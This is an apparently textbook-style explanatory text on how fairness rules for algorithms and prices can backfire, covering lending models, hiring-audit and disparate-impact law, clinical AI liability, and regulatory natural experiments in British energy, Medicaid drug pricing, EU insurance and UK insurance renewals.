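So far we have treated applicants' chances of success as fixed, but people can often improve them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury studied this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, two groups of workers are equally able, and each worker decides whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see who has trained, only an imperfect test result. They set a higher pass mark for a group if they believe few of its members have trained.

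A worker's expected gain from training is

ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)],

where ω is the value of getting the job, s is the pass mark, and F_u and F_q are the shares of untrained and trained workers who score below it. Training pays only to the extent that it improves the worker's chance of passing.

Suppose the job is worth $10,000 and scores run from 0 to 1, with F_q(s) = s² and F_u(s) = 2s − s².

| Pass mark | Trained workers who pass | Untrained workers who pass | Gain from training |
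|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 1% | $1,800 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | $5,000 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 81% | $1,800 |

If training costs most people about $3,000, few will train when the pass mark is 0.9, because even trained workers usually fail. Employers then see that few members of the group are qualified and keep the high mark. The employers' low opinion of the group is self-fulfilling, even though the group is no less able than the other.

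A rule that makes employers hire the same share of each group can break this cycle. If employers lower the mark to 0.5, training becomes worthwhile, more people train, and employers come to think better of the group. Eventually they would hire equal shares without the rule.

But if so few people have trained that employers must lower the mark to 0.1 to meet the rule, training is worth no more than before, because most people will get the job without it. Few people then train, so employers keep the mark low and still have a low opinion of the group. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. They find the good and bad outcomes equally plausible, and show that the rule can leave fewer members of the group qualified than before. Their model cannot show which outcome is more common, because that depends on how real employers and lenders have responded to such rules.

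### Short-term costs and long-term gains

A rule that costs the lender money at first may pay off later if borrowers improve. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure this cost as the share of the best possible profit that a fair lender gives up. In the lending example, this share is 10% when m is 0.78, 40% when it is 0.72 and 50% when it is 0.65. Jabbari and Wang look for the worst case under a different rule, which limits the gap between the two groups' average scores after the loans.

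Over a single round of lending, the cost can provably approach 100% of profit as the permitted gap approaches zero. This is possible even when the two groups start with almost identical scores.

The cost can become very small over many rounds of lending. Jabbari and Wang divide applicants by whether a loan is profitable and whether it is likely to raise the applicant's score. They call people who lose the lender money now but are likely to improve "investment candidates". The protected applicants with a 0.78 chance of repaying are investment candidates, while those with a 0.72 chance would be neither profitable nor likely to improve. If the lender keeps lending to everyone who is likely to improve, most of them eventually reach the top score and stay profitable, so the early losses become small relative to the later profits.

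They simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The lender that invested in improvement narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than both a lender that maximised each round's profit and one that forced the expected gap to zero in every round. This suggests that a strict rule applied each year may be a poor way to reach equality in the long run.

The proofs rely on generous assumptions. In the version where each loan immediately changes a borrower's score, people likely to improve must almost never default, and those with the top score must always repay. By contrast, borrowers with a 0.78 chance of repaying default 22% of the time. Costs were still low in the simulation, which relaxed one of these assumptions but used artificial borrowers.

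Jabbari and Wang also assume a single lender that stays in business long enough to recover its early losses. In practice, a borrower whose score has improved can move to a competitor, so the lender that took the risk may never earn the profit. If it could keep the borrower, a patient lender would make these loans even without a fairness rule.

### What US law requires

New York City's hiring-audit law, Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, relies on a comparison of approval rates. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

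If the lender in the example were an employer, its ratio would be 20/60, or 0.33, without a rule. Under equal approval rates, the ratio would be 1 in all three cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it pressures employers mainly through publicity and the risk that someone will use the figures in a lawsuit.

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of adverse impact. This looser standard can do more harm than strict equality. Suppose m is 0.69. Under strict equality, the lender levels down and the protected group's benefit stays at 12. Under a four-fifths rule, the lender can keep all 60 good borrowers in the other group by approving 48 people in the protected group. Of those 48 loans, 28 are harmful, and the protected group's benefit falls to about 5.3. The harmful loans are profitable under the looser rule because each one lets the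 lender keep 1.25 good borrowers in the other group instead of one.

The ratio matters in court because of disparate-impact doctrine. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate and had no proven connection to the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. As in the lending version described earlier, an employer can defend a practice with an unequal effect by showing that it is job-related and necessary, unless the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative.

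This is more lenient than a parity rule. In the lending example, every policy that narrows the approval gap earns less than 40, so a lender facing a similar test could argue that no alternative meets its needs equally well. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how much lost profit a court thought reasonable. Wilms and Heitz show that an expert can estimate the best available trade-off between profit and fairness from each group's distribution of success probabilities, without building a new model. Such an estimate could help a court decide whether a better alternative existed.

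US law also limits how firms may close a gap. The 1991 statute forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex, although separate cut-offs are the most profitable way to equalise approval rates. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned levelling down. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Nobody gained a promotion, and the candidates who had done well lost their chance at one. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken the law, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

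Federal agencies have since retreated from the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, arguing that the doctrine pushes businesses towards racial balancing (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment law, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rules in April 2026.

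An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 law. But a lender that now watches its approval rates less closely may return to a single cut-off of 0.8. In the example, the 40 protected applicants who would then lose their loans are worse off if their chance of repaying is 0.78 and better off if it is 0.72.

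## What happens when the deployer also chooses how accurate to make the model?

The lender in the last section had a fixed model and chose only its cut-offs. A real lender also decides how accurate to make the model. It can buy more data, correct old records or pay for more testing, and it stops when another dollar of spending brings in less than a dollar. A fairness rule can change how much it spends. If the rule makes accuracy less profitable, the lender may settle for a less accurate model, which makes more mistakes about everyone.

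### Why a monopolist gets quality wrong

Accuracy is a kind of quality, and economists showed in the 1970s that a monopolist distorts quality as well as price. Spence (1975) traced the problem to prices, which don't reflect how much most buyers value quality. Suppose an improvement costs $3 per customer and is worth $5 to the average customer, but only $1 to the customer who was barely willing to buy. The firm can add only $1 to its price without losing that customer, so it may not make the improvement.

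Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a seller that knows how tastes vary but can't tell buyers apart before a sale, so it offers several versions and lets buyers choose. Suppose keen buyers value each point of quality at $10, casual buyers value it at $6, and there are equal numbers of each. A product of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make. The quality that maximises casual buyers' value minus the production cost is 6, but the seller offers them 2. If the basic version were any better, keen buyers would switch to it unless the seller cut the price of the premium version.

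| Per pair of buyers | No rule | Minimum quality of 3 | Minimum quality of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | Quality 2 for $12 | Quality 3 for $18 | Withdrawn |
| Premium version | Quality 10 for $92 | Quality 10 for $88 | Quality 10 for $100 |
| Casual buyer's surplus | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Keen buyer's surplus | $8 | $12 | $0 |
| Profit | $52 | $51.50 | $50 |
| Total welfare | $60 | $63.50 | $50 |

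A minimum quality of 3 raises total welfare, but keen buyers get the whole benefit. A minimum of 6 would suit casual buyers best if they could still buy, but the seller withdraws the basic version once the minimum passes 4. Keen buyers then lose their $8 too, because they can no longer switch to a cheaper version.

Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987), in *Monopoly and Quality Distortion*, found that minimum quality standards have an ambiguous effect on welfare because they may exclude some consumers. A slight price ceiling, by contrast, improves quality at the bottom of the range and raises welfare. In the example, a ceiling of $90 raises the quality of the basic version from 2 to about 2.07 and total welfare from $60 to about $60.26. The quality of the premium version falls to 9.83, which fits the finding in Besanko (1988), *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm*, that price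 ceilings lower quality for the keenest buyers.

An equal-accuracy rule is closer to requiring the seller to offer everyone the same quality. Hermalin and Katz (2006), in *The Economics of Product-Line Restrictions*, analysed such a requirement during the debate over whether internet providers should be allowed to sell service at different speeds. Buyers who value quality least usually lose the service, those in the middle get better quality and those who value it most get worse quality. In one example, households' values for quality are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The provider serves everyone above 1/2 when it can offer a full range of qualities, but only those above 2/3 when it must offer one, and no household gains. In another example, where every household values quality highly, almost all gain.

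Hermalin and Katz also find that the requirement changes nothing if better quality costs no more to supply, because the provider would then sell only one version anyway. This condition may not hold for AI models, even though software costs little to copy, because a model that is accurate for one group may need new data before it is accurate for another.

### When a lender buys accuracy for itself

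A lender pays for a more accurate model to separate applicants who will repay from those who won't, so how much it spends depends on how much money that separation makes. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) work out how a fairness rule affects this spending.

In this setup, each applicant is either good, meaning they would repay, or bad. A model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. If the lender makes no effort, both groups' scores are spread evenly over the whole range, so the lender learns nothing from them. With effort s, bad applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 − γs and good applicants' from γs to 1, so anyone who scores above 1 − γs is certainly good.

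The number γ is a group's learning efficiency. Fu and colleagues assume that it is lower for the protected group (γ_p) than for the other group (γ_o), so the same effort leaves more overlap between the protected group's good and bad applicants. Their reasons include scarcer data, poorer records and features that predict less well for that group. As evidence, they trained several standard models on 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. The best model classified 73% of men and 65% of women correctly. On a German credit dataset, the figures were 79% and 74%.

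They compare equal opportunity with equal treatment, which requires one cut-off for everyone and which they regard as the current position in US law. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of good applicants in each group. Because the protected group's good applicants are harder to recognise, the lender can do this only by setting a lower cut-off for that group.

Let G_p and G_o be what the lender would earn by approving every good applicant in the protected and other groups, and L_p what it would lose by approving every bad applicant in the protected group. Lending to everyone in either group would lose money or at best break even. The cost of effort is τ(s). In the main case, the profit expressions in the supplement, *“Un”Fair ML Algorithms*, simplify to

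equal treatment: G_o γ_o s/(1 − γ_o s) + [L_p γ_p − (L_p − G_p)γ_o] s/(1 − γ_p s) − τ(s)

equal opportunity: (G_o + G_p − L_p) γ_o s/(1 − γ_o s) + L_p γ_p s/(1 − γ_p s) − τ(s).

For the same effort, profit is lower under equal opportunity by

(L_p − G_p) γ_o s [1/(1 − γ_o s) − 1/(1 − γ_p s)].

This amount grows as s rises, so equal opportunity works like a tax on accuracy. A better model lets the lender lower its cut-offs and approve more good applicants. Under equal treatment, the lender lowers both groups' cut-offs by the same amount, but under equal opportunity it must lower the protected group's cut-off by more, which brings in extra borrowers who default.

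### A case in which both groups lose approvals

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, half of them good. A repaid loan earns the lender $800 and a default costs it $1,200. Learning efficiency is 1 for the other group and 0.8 for the protected group. Effort costs $626,800 × s/(1 − s), the same form of cost curve that Fu and colleagues use.

| | No rule | Equal treatment | Equal opportunity, model unchanged | Equal opportunity, lender adjusts the model |
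|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on accuracy | $589,000 | $348,000 | $348,000 | $190,000 |
| Good applicants approved, protected group | 316 | 250 | 278 | 151 |
| Good applicants approved, other group | 470 | 278 | 278 | 151 |
| Bad applicants approved, protected group | 0 | 50 | 78 | 37 |
| Profit | $40,000 | $14,000 | $2,900 | $7,800 |

If the lender kept the model it had under equal treatment, equal opportunity would get loans to 28 more good borrowers in the protected group, but the lender's profit would fall to $2,900. It earns more by cutting its spending on accuracy almost in half. With a worse model, it can be confident that fewer people will repay, so it raises its cut-off from 0.64 to 0.75 for the protected group and 0.77 for the other. Good borrowers in the two groups are now equally likely to get a loan, but much less likely than before. The protected group's approved borrowers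 are also slightly more likely to default, which Fu and colleagues prove always happens in their main case.

The first column is not in their comparison, but it follows from the same model. A lender that may use group membership freely holds the protected group to a stricter cut-off and approves only people it is certain about. It also keeps the full reward for accuracy, so it spends much more on accuracy and approves more good applicants in both groups. Equal treatment therefore backfires here too when compared with having no rule.

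Fu and colleagues prove that, with this cost curve, fewer of the protected group's good applicants get loans under equal opportunity than under equal treatment if

G_p/L_p ≤ 1 − {[1 − σ²(2 − σ)²] / [(1 − σ²)(2 − σ)²]} × γ_p/γ_o,

where σ measures how costly it is to learn. In the example σ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.93 and G_p/L_p is 0.67. Fu and colleagues describe the condition as one of a risky market, but the market need not be very risky. Across all the learning costs and efficiency gaps that their model allows, the right-hand side never drops below about 0.88. The protected group therefore loses whenever L_p is at least 14% larger than G_p.

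### What the result depends on

This result depends heavily on how cost rises with effort. In the example, cost rises in much the same way as revenue, so the lender's profit barely changes over a wide range of effort, and a small tax on accuracy causes a large cut in effort. If cost instead rises with the cube of effort, and is scaled so that the lender chooses the same model under equal treatment, the lender cuts effort by only about 5% when equal opportunity replaces equal treatment. The share of the protected group's good applicants who get loans then rises from 50% to 51%, and the harm disappears. Telling which case applies to a real lender requires knowing how its costs rise as its model improves.

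Fu and colleagues' evidence on learning efficiency does not settle this either. Their tests show that models were less accurate for women on the loan data, but not how much another dollar of spending would improve accuracy for each sex.

The model also has only one kind of effort, which improves accuracy for both groups at once. The computer scientists who proposed equal opportunity in 2016 expected it to encourage investment, because it makes the lender bear the cost of its uncertainty about the protected group. The profit expressions partly support this. For a given s, a small increase in γ_p is worth more to the lender under equal opportunity than under equal treatment, by about 14% at the example's starting point. A lender that could spend money specifically on understanding the protected group might therefore spend more under equal opportunity, provided it did not cut its general effort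 too far. In the example, the cut is large enough to outweigh this incentive.

Fu and colleagues find that effort still falls when the two groups have the same default rate or different sizes, and when many identical lenders compete until none makes a profit. They prove the same for any rule that makes the lender set a lower cut-off for the protected group than for the other. They also consider lenders that learn from experience, so that approving more people this year improves next year's model. In a risky market, equal opportunity makes these lenders approve fewer people in the first year, so they learn less.

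In another extension, equal opportunity encourages the protected group's applicants to improve until they default no more often than applicants from the other group. The lender still puts less effort into the model's accuracy than under equal treatment. But this compares only the lender's effort, and a group whose members had become more likely to repay might be better off even with a less accurate model.

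Fu and colleagues leave prejudiced lenders out of their analysis, although they call such lenders the main reason for anti-discrimination law. They say they are not defending equal treatment, and they recommend narrowing the gap in learning efficiency itself, for example through better data, which would remove the conflict between the two rules.

### The US rule on clinical algorithms

In medicine, the person held responsible for unfair results often did not build the model. A 2024 US regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. As Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) explain in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, the rule covers flowcharts, equations and calculators as well as AI, and it prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

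Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use any of these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The Department of Health and Human Services declined to hold providers strictly liable, but when it proposed the rule, it said they could be liable for decisions based on an algorithm that someone else developed. The rule covers developers only if they receive federal money themselves.

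The regulation does not require equal accuracy, and a difference in accuracy between groups is not necessarily unlawful. Lawyers have not settled how far the general ban on discrimination applies to a tool that works less well for one group but does not use a protected trait as an input.

The regulation was still in force in October 2026, but the 2025 executive order on disparate impact, described earlier, makes enforcing the parts based on unequal effects a low priority.

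### How liability changes the use of clinical AI

Luan and colleagues model an AI firm that sells a diagnostic tool and a physician who decides when to use it. The firm earns a fee for each use and chooses the tool's accuracy for each group of patients. Accuracy costs more to achieve for the protected group because good data are scarcer.

The physician must choose between two treatments, one of which is right. If q is her confidence in the treatment she would choose unaided, and ρ is the tool's accuracy, she uses the tool when

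(ρ − q)b − c + r − (1 − ρ)ℓ > 0.

b is the benefit of the right treatment, and c is the burden each use places on the patient, in money or distrust. r is the physician's reward for using the tool, and ℓ is the liability she expects if she follows a wrong recommendation, both measured by how much she cares about them. She faces liability only for protected patients, and only if the tool is less accurate for them.

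In the following example, the right treatment is worth 100, each use costs the patient 18, and the physician's reward counts for 16. The groups are the same size, and accuracy is 2.5 times as expensive for the protected group. The firm's fee leads it to choose the accuracies in the first column. The last two rows give the tool's average effect on all patients in a group, compared with having no tool.

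| | No liability | Liability just below 12.8 | Equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, protected group | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| Accuracy, other group | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Cases in which the physician uses the tool, protected group | 24% | 19% | 36% |
| Cases in which the physician uses the tool, other group | 66% | 66% | 36% |
| Average effect, protected group | −2.40 | −1.30 | −2.52 |
| Average effect, other group | +0.33 | +0.33 | −2.52 |

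As liability rises from zero, the physician uses the tool for fewer protected patients. The firm responds by making it a little more accurate for them, but not enough to reverse the decline. Once liability passes 12.8, the firm earns more by selling a tool that is equally accurate for both groups, which ends the liability in this model. The physician then uses it for protected patients more often than she did when liability was zero. With different costs and fees, use begins to recover before the firm makes this switch.

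A provider that openly used AI less for Black patients would be discriminating. Luan and colleagues therefore expect the lower use to appear where it is hard to audit, such as how quickly a physician turns to the tool when she is unsure. Lower use could also leave fewer records from protected patients for training the next version.

But less use can help patients. In the example, the physician's reward leads her to use the tool when it does more harm than good, so liability cuts the protected group's average loss from 2.40 to 1.30. In the numerical cases that Luan and colleagues examine, the level of liability that is best for patients overall is always just before or just after the point at which the firm switches.

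The switch depends on the model's assumption that equal accuracy ends the physician's liability, but the actual regulation contains no such exemption. If courts gave providers credit for reasonable efforts, a firm might have reason to narrow the accuracy gap without closing it.

### Why requiring equal accuracy can hurt both groups

If there is no liability and the regulator requires equal accuracy, the outcome in the example goes straight from the first column of the table to the last, and both groups are worse off. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points for the other group but rises by only 6 for the protected group, because the firm finds it cheaper to cut accuracy where it is high than to raise it where it is low.

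The other patients lose because the tool has become much worse for them. The protected patients also lose, since the physician trusts the improved tool more and uses it more often. Even when she has no idea which treatment is right, a 70% accurate tool improves the expected result by only 20, at a cost of 18. In most cases where she uses it, she already has some idea, so the improvement is smaller than the cost to the patient.

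But the tool was already a poor one for protected patients. At 64% accuracy, it added at most 14 and cost 18, so a physician who cared only about her patients would never have used it for them. More generally, without liability, the requirement can lower the protected group's average benefit only if the tool was not worth its cost even in toss-up cases. The harm comes from rewarding physicians for using a poor tool. Luan and colleagues find that if using AI brought the physician a net penalty, such as a loss of reputation, the requirement would help protected patients and hurt the others.

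When the firm already faces liability, the equal-accuracy requirement can harm protected patients in more cases, including when the tool was worth using for some of them. Equal accuracy removes that liability, which may have been limiting overuse. If the fee is high enough, however, the firm has reason to invest heavily in accuracy. The requirement then raises accuracy for the protected group enough to make that group better off, although the other group still loses.

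Luan and colleagues get similar results when the firm also sets its price and when physicians start with different beliefs about each group. They suggest pairing accuracy standards with payment rules that do not reward indiscriminate use. In the example, a physician who gave no weight to her reward would use the 70% accurate tool in only 4% of cases, and her patients would benefit slightly.

### Equal errors or better terms for the worst-off group

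In Elmachtoub and colleagues' model, a seller equalises its errors across groups by making its estimate for the better-predicted group less accurate. This may raise or lower that group's price.

The delivery company example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the company's estimate is more accurate for the poorer district, its past price there was always $50, and closing the accuracy gap requires an extra squared error of 25. Each extra dollar on the price actually loses one subscriber. The company can meet the rule by assuming that each dollar loses either 0.9 or 1.1 subscribers, because at $50 either assumption makes its forecast wrong by 5 subscribers, which is a squared error of 25.

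| | Best estimate | Assumes 0.9 lost per dollar | Assumes 1.1 lost per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, poorer district | $40.00 | $43.89 | $36.82 |
| Consumer surplus, poorer district | $450 | $341 | $551 |
| Profit from poorer district | $900 | $885 | $890 |

An auditor who measures prediction error would give the last two columns the same score. The company may not know it has made a choice, because standard optimisation software returns one solution without indicating that there is another. If the software picks at random, the district's expected surplus falls to about $446. A company that checked both options would prefer the one with the lower price because it reduces profit less, so in this case closer attention to profit would help the protected group.

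Elmachtoub and colleagues also study what they call Rawlsian fairness rules, which aim to improve the worst terms any group gets instead of closing a gap. When applied to prices, such a rule amounts to a ceiling, which can help both the seller and its customers if the seller has been overcharging by mistake.

In one of their examples, scaled up to 1,000 potential customers, the number of people in the higher-paying group who buy at price p is 1,000 − 250p, and supply costs nothing. The most profitable price is $2, but the seller underestimates how strongly these customers react to price and charges about $2.16. A ceiling of $2 raises its profit from $994 to $1,000 and the group's consumer surplus from $425 to $500. Any ceiling between about $1.85 and $2.16 leaves both the seller and this group better off than with no ceiling. The lower-paying group pays less than the ceiling, so its price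 does not change.

The seller gains only because its estimate led it to overprice the group. If it had underpriced the group or estimated demand correctly, a binding ceiling would have reduced its profit. In Elmachtoub and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 artificial customers, every price ceiling reduced the seller's profit. A mild ceiling imposed while the software estimated demand raised consumer surplus by about 5% and reduced profit by less than 0.2%. The strictest ceiling raised consumer surplus by 79% and reduced profit by 14%.

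## What happened when regulators banned price differences?

Regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union have banned or limited price differences. Economists can study such a rule as a natural experiment by comparing prices before and after it, or by comparing firms that had to change a lot with firms that had to change little. The regulators did not introduce these rules at random, so other events at the time may explain part of each result.

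### British electricity, 2009 to 2012

Until the late 1990s, each of 14 regions in Great Britain had a single electricity supplier. The markets then opened, and the former monopolies began selling in one another's regions. By 2002, mergers had left five large electricity firms and British Gas, known together as the Big Six. *Non-discrimination clauses in the retail energy sector* (Hviid and Waddams Price, 2010) reports that households could save about 10% of their bill by leaving their regional incumbent, but almost half stayed.

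The five electricity firms charged about 10% more in their home regions than elsewhere, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, found no difference in costs to justify the gap. From September 2009, Ofgem barred suppliers from offering different terms to different groups of customers "without objective justification". The rule exempted suppliers with fewer than 50,000 customers and would lapse in July 2012 unless Ofgem renewed it (Ofgem, *Consultation on the Undue Discrimination Prohibition standard licence condition*, 2012).

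Ofgem wanted to help people who had never switched supplier, because they were more likely to be vulnerable. They paid the higher price, so a one-price rule would have helped them if each supplier had been a monopolist. But many vulnerable households had switched. In a 2005 survey that Hviid and Waddams Price used, 47% of low-income households were still with the regional incumbent, compared with 42% of all households. The survey also found that 24% of households with at least one sign of vulnerability had already moved to a cheaper electricity firm from another region, so they stood to lose from the rule.

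Several economists warned that the rule would weaken competition. The former electricity monopolies had, on average, 57% of their customers in their home regions. A firm that wanted to undercut a rival elsewhere would now have to offer the same low price to that majority, so it would do better to raise its price away from home and lose some customers there. If every firm did this, each would face less competition in its home regions. According to *Retail price regulation in the British energy industry* (Crampes and Laffont, 2016), George Yarrow resigned from Ofgem's governing authority over the decision.

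Ofgem reported that the average difference between a supplier's standard tariffs in its home region and elsewhere fell from over £30 a year to about £13 by January 2011, and it considered the rule a success. Stephen Littlechild, who had designed BT's price cap and later regulated the electricity industry, disagreed and told Ofgem that the rule "has not in fact protected customers" (Littlechild, 2012). The gap could have narrowed because home prices fell or because the lower prices elsewhere rose. Wholesale energy costs were changing too much for a simple before-and-after comparison to show which.

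*Non-discrimination clauses* (Waddams Price and Zhu, 2016) examined how the Big Six responded to one another by testing whether one firm's price changes helped to predict another's. It used their standard tariffs in each region from 2005 to 2013, leaving out the months when firms were adjusting to the rule.

Before the rule, in 7 of the 14 regions, the cheapest electricity firm from outside the region raised its price by less after the incumbent raised its own. In the Midlands, an extra £100 on the incumbent's increase typically reduced the rival's next increase by £23.50. After the rule, this pattern appeared in only one region. In the Manweb region, an extra £100 on the incumbent's increase now added £36 to £42 to the rival's next increase. The contrast weakened when Waddams Price and Zhu moved the dates dividing the two periods, which suggests that the rule caused the change, although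 they accept that their method cannot prove it.

Switching rates also halved between 2008 and 2013. Suppliers' profit margins rose from near zero when the rule began to just over £100 per customer in 2013. Since the regional price gap had been less than £30, Waddams Price and Zhu conclude that all customers were probably paying more, including the ones Ofgem had wanted to protect.

The evidence for weaker competition is stronger than the evidence for that last conclusion. Profits depend on costs as well as competition, and Hviid and Waddams Price acknowledge that falling wholesale prices contributed to the early rise in margins. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, later collected the suppliers' own accounts in an appendix, *The pricing strategies of the Six Large Energy Firms*. RWE said its reasons for discounting outside its home regions had already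 been fading, and SSE said the rule only sped up a change it was already making. All six firms also stopped selling door to door in 2011 and 2012, which probably reduced switching.

The rule also had a large exemption, because Ofgem let suppliers attract new customers with temporary offers. Competition therefore moved from standard tariffs to these offers, many of which were online. Vulnerable households were less likely to have broadband, and customers who did nothing when an offer ended went back to a standard tariff. The CMA found that the electricity firms' margins on these offers were still more likely to be lower outside their home regions.

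At the same time, Ofgem introduced a second rule, against unjustified price differences between payment methods. Every supplier competed hardest for customers who paid by direct debit, and Hviid and Waddams Price expected this competition to pull down prices for poorer customers who paid in other ways. But they warned that the regional rule might weaken this competition and so undermine the payment rule. Ofgem found that customers who paid in arrears were soon paying a larger premium than before.

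Crampes and Laffont show that weaker competition does not always hurt consumers. In their model, two firms each have a monopoly over their loyal customers and compete for a third group of active customers. Under a one-price rule, one firm may leave the active customers to the other. In one example, scaled up here, the remaining firm cuts its loyal customers' price from 100 to 33 and raises the active customers' price from zero to 33. The two groups' combined consumer surplus rises by 19%. If the active customers are willing to pay 50 instead of 33, the firm charges both groups 50, and their combined surplus falls by 25%. In both versions, the remaining firm's loyal customers gain, and the other firm's loyal customers pay the same as before.

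Even so, Crampes and Laffont accept that price differences turned out better for British consumers, and they call the rule a useful market experiment because it had an expiry date. Ofgem proposed a two-year extension in February 2012 but decided against it that October. The CMA, the competition regulator, concluded in its *Energy final report summary* that the ban had neither promoted effective competition nor benefited customers.

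### Medicaid's best-price rule, 1990

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By 1990, hospitals and private health plans were negotiating drug discounts that Medicaid did not receive. Congress therefore required manufacturers to pay Medicaid a rebate from 1991. The rebate on a brand-name drug had to be at least 12.5% of its average price, and larger if another buyer was getting a better deal. This made deep discounts to other buyers more expensive to offer, although manufacturers could still charge different buyers different prices.

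Suppose a drug costs $10 a unit to make and normally sells for $100. A hospital chain will buy 10 units at $60 or 6 units at $87.50. Without the rule, the manufacturer charges the chain $60, because it earns $500 at that price and $465 at $87.50. Now suppose Medicaid buys 15 units and pays $87.50 after the minimum rebate. If the manufacturer charges the chain $60, it must charge Medicaid $60 too, and it loses $412.50 on the Medicaid sales. It therefore charges the chain $87.50. Medicaid saves $12.50 a unit instead of the $40 that Congress might have expected, and the chain pays 46% more per unit than it would without the rule.

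Fiona Scott Morton tested for this effect in *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (1997). Prices of brand-name drugs that faced generic competition rose by about 4% on average after the rule. Prices of brands still under patent did not rise significantly, so a general increase in drug prices is a less likely explanation. Generic manufacturers also raised their prices more in markets where they had fewer competitors.

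The largest discounts shrank by much more than 4%. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1996 that the average best-price discount on brand-name drugs had fallen from over 36% in 1991 to 19% in 1994. Veterans' hospitals also faced higher prices, because their discounts counted towards Medicaid's best price until Congress exempted them in 1992.

Some of these increases might have happened anyway. Brand-name manufacturers sometimes raise prices once generics have taken their most price-sensitive customers, and this would affect the same drugs whose prices Scott Morton found had risen. Medicaid still gained, since it was guaranteed a rebate whatever other buyers paid. The rule therefore did not backfire in the sense used here, though its costs fell on other buyers, some of whom also served poor patients.

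### Insurance premiums for men and women, 2012

An exemption in EU equality law used to let countries allow different insurance premiums for men and women if statistics supported the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exemption, and the European Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011. Insurers had to stop using sex to set premiums in new contracts from 21 December 2012.

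The court was enforcing equal treatment, so the rule was not meant to benefit any one group. Young women had been paying less than young men for car insurance because their claims cost less. Men had been getting larger pensions for the same money because they die younger on average. Equal terms would therefore help women buying pensions and hurt young women who drove.

Before the ban, the Association of British Insurers forecast that it would raise young women's car insurance premiums by about 25% and cut young men's by about 10%. With these changes, insurers would collect the same total revenue if about 64% of the young drivers they covered were men. The common premium would then be closer to what men had been paying, so women's premiums would change more.

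Men's and women's average premiums did not converge. The *Guardian* reported in 2017 that men using the British price-comparison site Confused.com were quoted about £100 a year more than women for car insurance, up from less than £30 when the ban began. Men and women still differed in the cars they drove, how far they drove and how often they had motoring convictions. The European Commission's guidelines let insurers use such facts to set premiums if they were genuine risk factors. For example, an insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, even though more men than women drive powerful cars.

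Insurers may also have used occupation as a proxy for sex. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the "Test-Achats Ruling"* (2015), Stephen McDonald of Newcastle University compared British car insurance quotes for people in different jobs. After the ban, young drivers in jobs held mostly by men faced higher premiums relative to those in jobs held mostly by women. A young woman in a mostly male job could therefore pay more both because insurers ignored her sex and because they considered her occupation.

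The widening gap in average quotes is weaker evidence of substitution than McDonald's comparison. Car insurance became more expensive for almost everyone in those years, which would widen a gap in pounds even if the percentage difference stayed the same. The averages also don't show what a man and a woman with the same car, job and driving record paid.

### Loyal insurance customers in the UK, 2022

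British home and motor insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then raise the price at each renewal, a practice called price walking. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that most firms used complex pricing techniques to identify the customers least likely to leave. Customers who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price.

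Since 1 January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. Like the Medicaid rule, this sets a limit in one direction only. Insurers can still charge more for higher risks.

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, by FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), covers more than 19 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. The insurers in the sample sold about 80% of home insurance and 57% of motor insurance by value.

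| Average premium | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +26% |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | 0% |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +24% |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +5% |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers roughly halved, from £95 to £49. In motor insurance, new customers were already paying £21 more than existing ones, and this gap grew to £109. Existing motor customers are much less likely to make expensive claims, yet before the rule they were paying almost as much as new customers. Chan and colleagues found that after the rule, insurers' expected profit margins in both markets rose much less steeply with the length of time a customer had stayed. An auditor who looked only at average prices would miss this and conclude that the motor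 rule had failed.

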